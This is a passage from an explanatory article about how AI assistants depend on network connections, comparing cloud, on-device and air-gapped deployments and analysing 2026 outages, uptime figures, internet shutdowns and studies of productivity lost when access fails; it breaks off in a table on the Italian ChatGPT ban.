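# How AI assistants depend on the internet, and what running them offline changes

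## Where an assistant runs and who controls it

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests made in ordinary language. The best-known assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run in data centres that their makers own or rent. The app on a phone or laptop mostly sends requests there and displays the replies, so it is of little use when the user's connection drops or the data centre has a fault. Other assistants run on the user's own machine, and some of these need no connection once installed.

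Outages are the most visible effect of this difference, but the company can also use the connection to replace the assistant's model with a newer one, monitor how people use it, or cut off a customer. Nobody can do any of this remotely on a machine that never goes online. The company that develops a model or offers an assistant is the *provider*. An organisation that uses an assistant in its own work, such as a hospital or a shipping line, is a *deployer*.

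### Models, weights and inference

The core of such an assistant is a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what text is likely to come next. Numbers called weights, or parameters, determine what the function does. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time over an enormous body of text until the model predicts well, and further training shapes the model to follow instructions. Small models have one or two billion weights, and some large ones have a trillion. The trained weights are stored in one or more files, which anyone with access can copy. Anyone with a copy can run the model on a machine with enough memory.

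*Inference* means running a trained model to produce an answer. Software first cuts the request into tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. The model then uses its weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these calculations. The weights stay the same throughout, so using a model neither updates its knowledge nor degrades it.

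That loop can run without the internet. A *cloud assistant* needs a connection because its loop runs on distant servers. The app sends the request to the servers, which do the inference and send the tokens back. In *local execution*, inference runs on a machine that the user or deployer has at hand. A program called an inference engine loads the weights from disk into memory and runs the same loop there. Google's documentation for Gemma, its family of downloadable models, lists llama.cpp and LM Studio as options for an ordinary computer.

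A modest computer can run an AI model without a network. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran three models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer with 16 GB of memory. They confined the software to the "loopback" interface, through which a computer can reach only itself, and confirmed that a request to the outside failed. The models still produced 1,500 responses, to 300 questions in five configurations, though the quality of those responses is a separate matter.

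### Three questions behind the word "offline"

Three questions about an assistant are worth asking separately: where inference runs, who controls the weights and their updates, and what data goes back to the provider. Products combine the answers in different ways, and people obscure those differences by using "offline", "local" and "private" almost interchangeably.

Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for Chrome, runs on the user's computer but remains under Google's control. According to Google's developer guide *Model management in Chrome* (2025, last revised November 2026), Chrome downloads the model when a website or other program first tries to use it, choosing a larger or smaller version after testing the graphics processor. The browser also installs replacements and deletes the model if disk space runs low, even in the middle of a session. Someone whose disk fills up while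 they are offline could lose the model and would have to reconnect to restore it.

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's phones and computers, has another way of separating where a request is processed from who can read it. When a task is too demanding for the device, the request may go to Private Cloud Compute, a server system Apple designed for the purpose. Apple states in a privacy notice of September 2026 that these servers use the data only to fulfil the request, and that Apple can neither see nor keep it. The company may still collect limited facts about the request, such as its approximate size, the feature involved and the time it took. So the text leaves the device, but if the system works as Apple describes, Apple's staff cannot read it. In June 2026 Apple extended the system beyond its own data centres, to Nvidia processors in Google's cloud, for its most capable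 server model.

An organisation can also keep its data on its own premises without controlling the software that processes it. Google sells Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), which lets organisations run Gemini on machines in their own buildings. In the "connected" version, customers can keep all their data on site and within their local network, according to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. They buy and maintain the hardware, which Google must certify. The guide's Chinese edition, *Gemini on GDC connected API 總覽*, states explicitly that Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are isolated environments whose memory the hardware encrypts. This suggests that customers host the model's weights but cannot copy them.

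*Offline operation* means local execution with no network connection in use, so an assistant can run locally without being offline. The two are easy to confuse in Apple's products, which combine local and networked features. An on-device model decides which notifications come first, but a description typed into the Image Playground app goes to a server, and a question to Siri about current events can set off a web search. The on-device part works without a connection, and Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to store their app's latest instructions on the device for that case.

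Outside developers can build the same mix of models into their own apps. Apple's programming reference, *Foundation Models*, covers models that run on the device, on Private Cloud Compute and on any other company's servers. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* explains that an app can switch between them during one session. One answer may come from the phone and the next from a data centre without any visible change in the app.

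### Four arrangements

Most available assistants fall into one of four arrangements. Google has a product in each, which makes the arrangements easier to compare and shows that you can't tell where an assistant runs from the company name on it.

| Arrangement | Example | Where inference runs | Who controls the weights and updates | What flows back to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud assistant | Gemini, the chat assistant | Google's servers | Google | Requests and answers pass through its servers |
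| Provider-managed on-device model | Gemini Nano in Chrome | The user's computer | Google, through the browser | By Google's account, none of the user's data; the browser still checks for updates |
| User-held model | Gemma 4 | Any suitable machine the holder chooses | The user or deployer | Nothing from the weights themselves; other software on the machine may send data |
| Provider's model in a closed network | Gemini on GDC air-gapped | The customer's data centre | Google issues the software; the customer brings it in | Nothing over a network |

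The entry on data for Gemini Nano comes from a statement Google gave the press in 2026. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes the company as saying the model works "without sending your data to the cloud". Google was responding to reports that Chrome could quietly take up to 4 GB of storage for the download, which suggests how little a user may have to do with a provider-managed model. Apple's on-device model is also provider-managed. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* says the model changes when a person updates the operating system, most recently to iOS 27 and its sister systems.

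According to Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models*, Gemma 4 was still the current generation of Google's downloadable models in November 2026. Anyone can download the files from the model-hosting websites Kaggle or Hugging Face, and may adapt them and use them commercially within Google's terms. The two smallest versions have about 2 and 4 billion "effective" parameters, roughly the sizes of the Gemini Nano variants in Chrome. A laptop could hold both of these Google models, but Chrome would replace or delete Gemini Nano by its own rules, while the Gemma file would stay the same until the laptop's owner changed or deleted it.

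An air-gapped network usually means one with no connection to the outside. According to Google's documentation, Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) air-gapped requires no connectivity to Google Cloud. Someone downloads the software elsewhere, carries it in on a portable drive, and compares a checksum (a short number calculated from the file) to verify that nothing has changed on the way. At the outset, the customer still depends on Google to survey the site and draw up the design, and on a hardware company to ship the racks. Gemini became generally available in this form in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). This was unusual at the time. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supported running its latest models on a customer's premises.

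Google's public documentation does not make fully clear what an air-gapped customer gets today. In its 2026 overview, Google offers "pretrained generative AI models" in a fully air-gapped environment, and the reseller Cirrascale advertises Gemini for such networks. But *Available Generative AI models*, Google's list for the air-gapped version, contains only two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search and cannot write an answer. The list may be out of date. A buyer would have to ask Google which version of Gemini is available.

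The user-held arrangement depends on *open weights*, which anyone may download, whatever the licence. Open weights can be too large for a personal machine. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Even when compressed to four bits per weight, as is common, a trillion weights occupy 500 GB. Google says the largest Gemma 4 model needs about 17.5 GB at four bits per weight, and the smallest needs 2.9 GB.

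Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that 49 billion of the model's parameters are "active", meaning that they take part in producing each token. The set of active parameters changes from token to token, so the machine normally has to keep all the parameters in memory, as is also the case for a Gemma model built on the same principle, according to Google's documentation. In practice an organisation would run Mistral Large 4 on its own servers or rented ones. If it rents servers in a distant data centre, it controls the weights but still depends on the internet. If another company runs the model and sells access to it, the customer is using a cloud assistant.

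### Degrees of disconnection

Many workable setups fall between a permanent connection and none at all. A ship may get a connection in port, and a factory may let files in but nothing out. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis divide this range into five "connectivity regimes". They wrote about the "edge", meaning computers close to where people or machines produce the data, but their scheme fits assistants generally.

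- C0, cloud-connected: the site has a persistent broadband link. Inference runs in the cloud, or partly there, and the provider manages updates continuously.
- C1, edge-assisted: the cloud is within reach, but concerns about delay or privacy favour local inference. The cloud serves as a *fallback*, a second way of getting an answer when the local model cannot give one.
- C2, offline-capable: inference is fully local, and the system works without a connection, synchronising at intervals.
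- C3, disconnected with controlled updates: the site has no routine two-way connection. New material arrives through approved channels, such as checked storage media or a one-way link.
- C4, air-gapped: no physical connection to outside networks exists. Staff install everything in advance and carry in any later changes by hand.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis present this classification as their own proposal, not an established standard, and other writers may draw the lines elsewhere. They use "air-gapped" strictly, so a network with a permanently installed data diode (a device that lets data through in only one direction) counts as C3, although some operators might call it air-gapped. The five regimes do not form a simple scale of connectivity, because C0 and C1 can have the same internet link and differ only in where inference runs.

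The scheme is useful mainly because it ties each regime to the risks that matter most there. At C0 and C1, the main risk is that data will leak over the network. At C3 and C4, that route is largely closed, and the main risks are the files and drives that people bring in and the people themselves. Disconnecting a system therefore changes which risks its operator has to guard against, but does not make the system safe in general.

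A cloud assistant can be the main tool only in C0, though it can serve as the fallback in C1. Apple Intelligence, which mixes local and server models, comes closest to C1. As Google describes it, Gemini on GDC air-gapped meets the definition of C4. A user-held model such as Gemma 4 can run in any regime from C1 to C4, because the regime depends on the model's surroundings rather than on the model file. The Raspberry Pi experiment only approximated C4 because it cut off the software's network access with an operating system setting, whereas a real air gap also involves locked rooms, rules for removable drives, and staff who might break those rules.

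## How a request reaches a cloud assistant, and where the path breaks

A question typed into ChatGPT or Claude passes through several companies' equipment before a model processes it, and the answer has to travel back. A fault almost anywhere along the way leaves the user without an answer, even when the model is running normally.

### The path of one request

The request begins on the user's device, where the app or browser puts the text and any attached files into a message. The app or browser then looks up the numerical address of the provider's service in the domain name system (DNS) and opens an encrypted connection to that address. An out-of-date app or a failed lookup can stop the request here. A clock set to the wrong date can also stop it, because the device may then reject the certificate that proves the service's identity.

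The message next crosses the local network, which may be a home router, an office network or the radio link to a mobile mast. Routers crash, signals fade, and some schools and employers block assistants at the firewall. The internet carrier (the company that sells the connection) then carries the message over its own cables to other networks. Cut cables, power failures and badly configured routes stop traffic at this stage, and governments can order carriers to block it.

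Large online services commonly put a content delivery network (CDN) in front of their own servers. A CDN consists of machines in many cities that accept connections close to the user, keep copies of fixed material such as images and program code, and filter out hostile traffic. Cloudflare runs one of the largest. A CDN has no stored answer to a new question, so it must forward the request to the provider. This is why an assistant's page can load normally and then return an error to every question. The filters guard against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic, but they sometimes discard genuine requests.

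Once the request reaches the provider's systems, software checks who the user is and what the account may use, and fetches the earlier part of the conversation. These steps can fail even when the models are working. On July 19, 2026, some ChatGPT users could not load or continue conversations for just under an hour. According to OpenAI's incident report (2026), maintenance had made a regional copy of the database behind an internal identity service unavailable, and the remaining capacity in that region could not carry the full load. Database requests slowed or failed, which increased the load on other services. The automatic failover moved too little traffic to healthy regions, so protective controls began rejecting requests to prevent a worse overload. Engineers started redirecting traffic by hand about 38 minutes after the trouble began.

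A program called a load balancer then routes the request to a data centre and a group of machines that hold the requested model. If its information is wrong, it can send requests to machines that are full or unreachable while others are idle. If demand exceeds capacity everywhere, it has to delay requests or reject them.

The model servers then run the inference loop on specialised processors. A large model often spans several processors, so the failure of one can stop the whole group. Each request may also depend on other services, such as file search or a check on uploaded images. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an alert from Microsoft's systems that shows how complicated these dependencies can get. Of the 82 failures listed in the alert, 52 were failed calls from one internal service to another, and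 six came from an application whose secret keys had expired.

Finally, the answer returns over the same connection, usually a few tokens at a time. The connection has to hold until the last token arrives, so a brief dropout is more likely to interrupt a long answer than a short one.

A cloud assistant can complete a request and still return a bad answer. Chen and colleagues studied incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024 and sorted the serious ones by symptom. Performance had degraded in 49.8% of cases and a deployment had failed in 35.7%. In the other 14.5%, the service returned invalid output, such as a poor or inappropriate answer to a simple prompt. An ordinary availability monitor would probably count many requests with invalid output as successes.

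### How small losses add up

Engineers call a chain like this a series system, because the whole works only when every part works. If the parts fail independently of one another, the availability of the whole is the product of the availabilities of the parts:

A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

Six parts that each work 99.9% of the time therefore give a service that works about 99.4% of the time.

The path to ChatGPT can be reduced to two parts, OpenAI's service and the user's link to it. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* recorded the figures on the providers' status pages on September 4, 2026. OpenAI then reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over the preceding 90 days. No comparable figure exists for a typical user's link, so suppose that it works 99.5% of the time, which means losing about 50 minutes a week. Then:

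0.9964 × 0.995 = 0.9914

In this example, the user can reach a working ChatGPT 99.14% of the time and loses about 18.5 hours in 90 days. OpenAI accounts for just under 8 of those hours and the link for just under 11. Most of the lost time comes from the link, although a user who sees an error message may not know that.

The assumption of independence hardly affects this result. The user would lose 18.6 hours if the two parts never failed at once, and would still lose 10.8 hours if every ChatGPT failure occurred during a link failure. Independence matters far more when someone adds a backup.

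### Why the figures disagree

The 99.64% in that calculation is OpenAI's own figure, and other ways of counting give very different results for the same service. OpenAI says on its status page that it reports availability "at an aggregate level across all tiers, models and error types", so an individual customer's availability may be higher or lower. A failure that hits one user in ten for an hour seems to count as much less than an hour of downtime.

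The incident record supports that reading. OpenAI published start and end times for disruptions on July 19, July 23 and September 3, 2026, all inside the 90-day window. These three alone lasted about 9 hours and 36 minutes in total, more than the 7 hours and 47 minutes implied by 99.64%. OpenAI's history lists 36 incidents for July. On September 4, Notebookcheck found Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, at 100% uptime, although OpenAI had named it as affected in all three disruptions.

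The figure also changes from quarter to quarter. For the period from December 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI reported 99.91% for ChatGPT, or about 2 hours lost in 90 days instead of 8.

Downdetector, a website that collects fault reports from the public, responds quickly, and on September 3 its reports rose before the official notices appeared. But the number of reports depends heavily on how many people use a service. ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 reports in the United States that day, against roughly 1,200 for Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, even though Grok was down for longer. Google's Gemini drew about 500 with no official outage, presumably some of them from people whose own Wi-Fi was at fault.

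Providers do not always notice a fault before their customers do. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. They link this partly to the immaturity of the services, nearly half of which were still in development or preview, and to monitors that engineers had adapted from older kinds of software. The monitor behind the alert described above raised the alarm only when more than 4% of calls had failed over the previous 60 minutes, so a sharp failure lasting two minutes could go unnoticed. These data end in early 2024, and monitoring may well have improved since then.

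### The AIDA registry

An outside record avoids some of these problems. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) assembled the AI Incident and Disruption Archive, which records failures at 30 providers of AI models, coding tools and internet infrastructure from January 2025 to late October 2026. Wu built it to study how outages affect the writing of trading software.

Wu collected 8,189 reports from official status pages, engineers' write-ups, archived web pages, services that copy status pages, news stories and developer forums. Many were duplicates. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, opened 35 consecutive hourly tickets for a single outage on July 10, 2026. After merging duplicates, Wu had 5,868 incidents, 3,085 of them at 17 companies that train and serve their own models. Official status pages or archived copies of them confirmed about 95% of the incidents at those companies.

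Wu then kept only the disruptions that would matter to a software developer and that lasted between 60 minutes and 24 hours. That left 709, with a combined length of 2,586.5 hours. Anthropic accounts for 303 (838 hours) and OpenAI for 175 (887 hours), so OpenAI's recorded disruptions were fewer but longer on average. The filter leaves out many disruptions, and it would exclude the identity-service failure of July 19, which lasted 57 minutes by OpenAI's times.

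In the 15,600 hours that Wu used for the trading study, at least one of the 17 companies had a qualifying disruption open for 2,215 hours, or 14% of the time. This figure combines all 17 companies, so it does not measure the downtime of any one assistant. The table converts the various measures to the same scale.

| Measure | What counts as lost time | Equivalent in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's uptime for ChatGPT, 99.64% | Failures, averaged over users and models | 7.8 hours |
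| OpenAI's uptime for its APIs, 99.94% | The same | 1.3 hours |
| Anthropic's uptime for claude.ai, 99.4% | Failures, averaged over users and models | 13 hours |
| Wu's total for OpenAI, 887 hours | Any qualifying disruption, however few users it affected | Up to 120 hours |
| Wu's total for 17 companies, 2,215 hours | A qualifying disruption at one company or more | 307 hours |

An API is an interface through which other companies' software calls a model. The uptime figures cover the 90 days to September 4, 2026, while Wu's totals cover about 22 months, so part of the gap may reflect real changes in reliability. Most of it probably comes from different definitions. OpenAI's average gives little weight to an error that affects a few customers, whereas Wu counts every hour until the company closes the incident. Someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant would want to know what share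 of their own requests fail, which they can learn only by keeping a log.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because the registry depends on what each company discloses. It lists only four incidents for Alibaba's Qwen service and two for Meta's, possibly because those companies publish less.

The figures on causes have the same problem. Among disruptions with a stated cause, Wu attributes 27% to a cloud company on which the provider depended, 20% to a new deployment or configuration change, 19% to too little capacity, 15% to software bugs and 14% to network routing. But 95% of the companies' status reports give no cause. If the same proportion applies to the 709 disruptions, the percentages are based on about 35 cases, and the 27% is only nine or ten of them. Those cases are unlikely to be typical, since companies have more reason to explain large failures than small ones,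 and may be more willing to explain failures that were someone else's fault.

### July 23, 2026: a network failure beneath OpenAI

One of the better-documented outages began outside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's incident report (2026), an infrastructure company that it does not name was doing routine network maintenance when the company's maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to additional devices. Some of these carried traffic into and out of the company's regions (groups of data centres in one area). As part of the work, the system removed routes that told other parts of the network where to send data.

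At 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, requests between OpenAI's services and the other systems they needed began to fail or time out. This affected ChatGPT, the API, Codex and features that handle files. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region at about 8:49. The infrastructure company reversed its change, and the region's connections were working again by about 11:26.

A second failure followed during the recovery, when the infrastructure company's automatic DDoS protection switched on in additional regions and dropped traffic. OpenAI does not explain what triggered it. One plausible explanation is that waiting apps all reconnected at once, which can produce the kind of sudden surge these systems look for. Engineers at the two companies had to lift the protection from critical systems and raise network limits before everything recovered at about 2:26 p.m. The disruption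 had lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes.

OpenAI's planned repairs concern the network, and nothing in its account points to a fault in a model. The company plans to run critical services in more regions, improve automatic traffic steering, make DDoS filtering more precise and regularly rehearse losing a region. It had also promised to improve automatic failover after the July 19 outage, four days earlier.

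The infrastructure company may have been Microsoft. Notebookcheck found that the latest report in the public history of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, was dated July 23 and concerned the West US region. The date and the kind of event match, but OpenAI has not confirmed that Microsoft was the company.

### September 3, 2026: several assistants at once

Six weeks later, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same Thursday morning. Walker (2026) observed that day in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it was unusual for all three services to go down together. The times below are Pacific and come from the companies' incident records, as reported in the press.

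| Service | Official incident | Explanation from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 to 9:16 a.m., several models | Infrastructure issues, not specified |
| Grok | From about 6:30 a.m., for 3 hours 37 minutes | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:58 to 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |
| Gemini | None | No confirmed outage |

SpaceXAI gave the most specific account. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes its apology to Grok users and "impacted compute partners" (companies that rent its machines) for "an outage at our Memphis compute center". SpaceXAI did not name the partners or disclose what had gone wrong.

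Anthropic is an obvious candidate. Earlier in 2026 it had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and the incidents for Claude and Grok began within minutes of each other. Still, this is an inference. SpaceXAI has more than one facility in the area, Anthropic also uses machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and "infrastructure issues" could describe a fault at any of them. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* noted that none of the companies had linked the incidents.

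The connection with ChatGPT is weaker. ChatGPT began to fail more than an hour after Claude and Grok, and an OpenAI spokesperson blamed a routing error that started at about 7:43. Some people on the social network X suggested that users had switched to ChatGPT when the other two stopped working, and that the extra load had made it fail. The timing fits, and a surge can expose a routing fault. But OpenAI did not mention a surge, and nobody has published traffic figures that would confirm or rule out this explanation.

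Other commentators blamed Azure's East US region. Notebookcheck found no entry for that region on that day in Microsoft's history of major incidents. Amazon and Google reported no cloud downtime either, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally.

Deployers had to respond to outages without knowing any of this. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) records that Duke University's IT office was tracking faults in Claude and in OpenAI's services at the same time. Nine minutes after OpenAI closed its incident, the office posted that OpenAI's services seemed to have recovered. It waited another hour and a half before confirming the recovery.

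### Why a second provider is not an independent backup

An obvious response to such a morning is to subscribe to two assistants. On paper the benefit is enormous. With a backup, the user loses service only when both providers fail together, and if their failures are independent, the chance of that is the product of the two chances of failure. Using the September figures for ChatGPT and claude.ai:

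0.0036 × 0.006 = 0.0000216

That comes to less than three minutes in 90 days, compared with almost eight hours for ChatGPT alone.

Unlike the earlier calculation, this one depends heavily on the assumption that the two services fail independently. If a tenth of ChatGPT's lost time came from a fault that also stopped Claude, the two would be down together for about 47 minutes in 90 days, roughly 17 times as long as if their failures were independent. On September 3 alone, OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents open for 78 minutes.

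That figure needs some care, because an open incident means a raised error rate, not a complete stop. An overlap also doesn't prove that two failures had a common cause. Based on Wu's totals, OpenAI and Anthropic could have disruptions open at the same time for up to about six hours in every 90 days purely by chance. The better reason to doubt that the failures are independent is that the services share, or may share, some of the things they need to run.

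Different assistants may depend on the same supplier. The July 23 failure happened inside a company that rents infrastructure to others. OpenAI's report does not establish that any other assistant was affected, but a second assistant relying on the same routes could have failed for the same reason. Because of Anthropic's lease, a customer who pays for Claude and keeps Grok as a backup may be relying on one owner's buildings for both. Anthropic also blamed "an upstream cloud provider" for a fault in two of its products on August 28.

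Demand could also link failures between assistants that share no hardware. If a large assistant fails and even a modest fraction of its users switch to a smaller one, the smaller one may not have enough capacity. A backup could therefore be least reliable when the most people need it. Whether this happened on September 3 is unknown.

Customers can do little to check for such links, because providers rarely publish where each model runs. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that businesses cannot judge how likely a joint failure is when providers leave the cause unclear. He still recommended using several models and planning how to work without them. That seems reasonable, since Gemini had no confirmed outage on September 3 and a ChatGPT customer with a Gemini account could probably have kept working.

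The user would reach even a fully independent second provider through the same internet link. In the earlier example, the user lost 18.5 hours in 90 days. Adding the second subscription cuts this to about 10.8 hours, all of it from the link, and more subscriptions would not reduce it further. A second carrier might help, and a model on the user's own machine needs no link, though its answers may be weaker.

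### When the user has no connection

The assumed 99.5% describes someone with a fairly good connection, which a large part of the world lacks. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated in November that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the population, were using the internet, which left 2 billion offline. The proportion online ranged from 93% in high-income countries to 32% in low-income ones. It was 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas.

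Most people who do not use the internet live within range of a mobile network. ITU estimates that networks of at least 3G standard reach 97% of people, which leaves about 250 million out of reach. Even if all of those people are offline, some 1.7 billion others have coverage and still do not use the internet. Cost is one barrier. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income, about three times ITU's 2% target. Many people also lack a phone or the skills to use one. Even a free cloud assistant is of no use to them, and a model that runs offline would still require a suitable device.

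ITU's figure counts people who use the internet but doesn't measure how often their connections work, so someone whose network fails every evening still counts as online. It doesn't show interruptions, including deliberate shutdowns.

In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, written for the campaign group Access Now and its partners, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) documented at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries during 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 shutdowns and India 65, together more than half the total. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases, followed by protests with 64.

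These numbers do not directly measure lost access to assistants. Access Now's definition includes blocks on particular platforms, and a government that blocks only WhatsApp leaves ChatGPT reachable. A shutdown can also cover one town or a whole country, and last a few hours or many months. Some shutdowns go unreported, so Rosson and Anthonio write "at least". At the end of 2025, 75 shutdowns were still in force.

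Satellite links can bypass the local carrier, but authorities and armed groups have begun to target them too. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of low-orbit satellite internet in 2025, up from four the year before. Soldiers can seize the terminals or jam the signal.

A shutdown can cut off nearly all of a country's internet traffic for months, as one did in Iran in 2026. Cloudflare (2026) tracked two national shutdowns there during the year, using the traffic that passes through its own network. The first began on January 8, amid protests, and traffic did not recover substantially until January 27. The second began on February 28, as the United States and Israel attacked the country, and traffic stayed well under 1% of its earlier level until a partial restoration on May 26, 87 days later. The monitoring group NetBlocks put the second shutdown at 2,093 hours of near-total isolation,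 according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026).

Those 2,093 hours are 24% of a year, so a typical user in Iran could have reached a foreign cloud assistant for at most about 76% of 2026, however reliable the assistant was.

The shutdown left the country physically connected. Cloudflare observed that nearly all of Iran's addresses under IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems, disappeared from view in January and had not returned by late May. But addresses under the older system, IPv4, stayed largely visible to the rest of the internet throughout both shutdowns, which suggests that the authorities filtered traffic or let through only what they had approved. Either method allowed them to make exceptions. Iran International's *Iran’s internet curbs choke AI startup opportunities* (2026), relaying a report in the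 Iranian newspaper *Shargh*, described a tiered system in which selected users could buy better connections. Large data packages cost about $12, in a country where the minimum wage was just over $90 a month. Other developers found they could no longer reach AI coding assistants reliably.

Access returned slowly and unevenly. At its peak on May 26, traffic reached only 40% of the year's highest level, and nearly 92% of web requests came from Tehran. On June 5, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) reported that connections were still extremely slow and many platforms remained restricted, although the government had announced a full restoration.

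## What people lose when the assistant stops

The same outage can disrupt some people's work more than others'. When an assistant fails for an afternoon, one person may wait until evening, another may do the task less well by hand, and a third may hardly notice. But a company whose software sends every customer message to a model may have nobody on duty to take over.

An outage can therefore delay work, leave people doing worse work on their own, or break a running system that calls the model. The evidence for delay is the strongest, and most of it concerns software developers. Findings on unaided work conflict, apparently because the result depends on how people used the assistant beforehand. The failure of running systems follows from how the software works, but there are few measurements of the resulting losses.

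### What a sudden loss can show

Comparing people who use an assistant with people who don't is a poor test of dependence, because the two groups differ to begin with. People choose when to adopt a tool, and that choice may reflect their skill, motivation or the demands of a project. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Code* that a sudden loss of access gives a cleaner estimate. An outage or a ban affects everyone at once, whatever their reasons for using the tool. Economists call this a natural experiment, because an outside event divides people into groups much as a researcher would.

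Most losses of access are short, so a drop in output measured this way may mean that people postponed work until the next day. A few days is also too short for people to relearn a skill or reorganise a team, so the results are weak evidence of what a permanent loss would do.

Researchers also rarely know who was using the assistant when it stopped, or who switched to another one within minutes. Including people who weren't using it or who quickly switched pulls the average effect towards zero. If a quarter of developers relied on an assistant and lost 20% of their output without it, average output across all developers would fall by only 5%.

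Outages are not perfectly random either, and a good study has to allow for this. Overload and new deployments cause many of them, and both are probably more common on busy working days, when people's output is also unusual.

### Delayed releases of trading software

Wu used the AIDA registry to study people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions that anyone can read). A typical program buys a token on one exchange and sells it at a higher price on another within a single transaction. Operators put a new program to work by publishing it on the blockchain, which leaves a dated public record.

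Wu followed 8,997 addresses, which are account identifiers, over 650 days and counted how many released a new trading program each day. A regression then related that count to the hours of disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI on the same day and on each of the three days before:

expected count on day t = exp(α + β₀Hₜ + β₁Hₜ₋₁ + β₂Hₜ₋₂ + β₃Hₜ₋₃ + weekday and month terms)

H is the number of hours of disruption, and each β measures how strongly those hours affect releases on the same day or up to three days later. The weekday and month terms account for regular weekly and seasonal patterns in work. For an eight-hour disruption, exp(8β₀) is the expected number of releases that day divided by the expected number on a similar day without a disruption.

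| Days after an eight-hour disruption | Addresses releasing a trading program, relative to normal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

A ratio of 1 means no change. The intervals for the same day and for day two lie entirely below 1, so those falls are probably not due to chance. The intervals for day one and day three include 1, so the rebound on day three may not be real. Wu suggests that a disruption during final testing delays a release due that day, while a disruption during earlier writing delays one due two days later. This is plausible, but the intervals are too wide to confirm it.

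Across the four days, the number of releasing addresses was about 15% below normal, so the rebound made up only part of the loss. The interval for that total is a fall of 0.1% to 30.6%, and a second method gives an interval that includes no change. Some of the missing releases may have come after those four days, or some may never have happened.

Eight hours is also longer than the 3.6-hour average for the 478 Anthropic and OpenAI disruptions that met Wu's criteria. In the model, each hour has the same proportional effect, about 5%, which implies a fall of roughly 17% on the day of an average disruption.

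A holiday, a wider network fault or something else besides the missing assistant might have slowed these operators down. To check, Wu looked at everything lasting that the same operators published, over 90% of which was unrelated to trading. The number of addresses publishing anything stayed close to normal, at 0.94 times its usual level (interval 0.84 to 1.05). The trading ratio was 0.72 times this general ratio (interval 0.51 to 1.00), so the difference is only just distinguishable from chance. Allowing for simultaneous cloud outages barely changed the main result.

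The pattern was weaker on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. Operators directly published 76% as many programs there as normal during OpenAI's outage hours. But the number of trading programs created on Base did not change across the outage hours of all 17 AI companies.

Wu cannot see which assistant each operator used, or whether they switched during a disruption, but the Ethereum results are still good evidence that outages delay specialised programming work.

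### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access there until April 28. The ban let researchers study an interruption that was much longer than an ordinary outage and limited to one country.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published the first estimate within weeks. They replaced that paper a year later with a larger one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, reached a very different headline result. Bonabi and colleagues then studied the whole ban. All three papers use public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and all three make the same basic comparison:

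effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in the comparison countries

| Paper | Developers | Period after the ban | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two business days, then three more | Releases down by about half for two days, among developers with an employer or other organisation on their profile |
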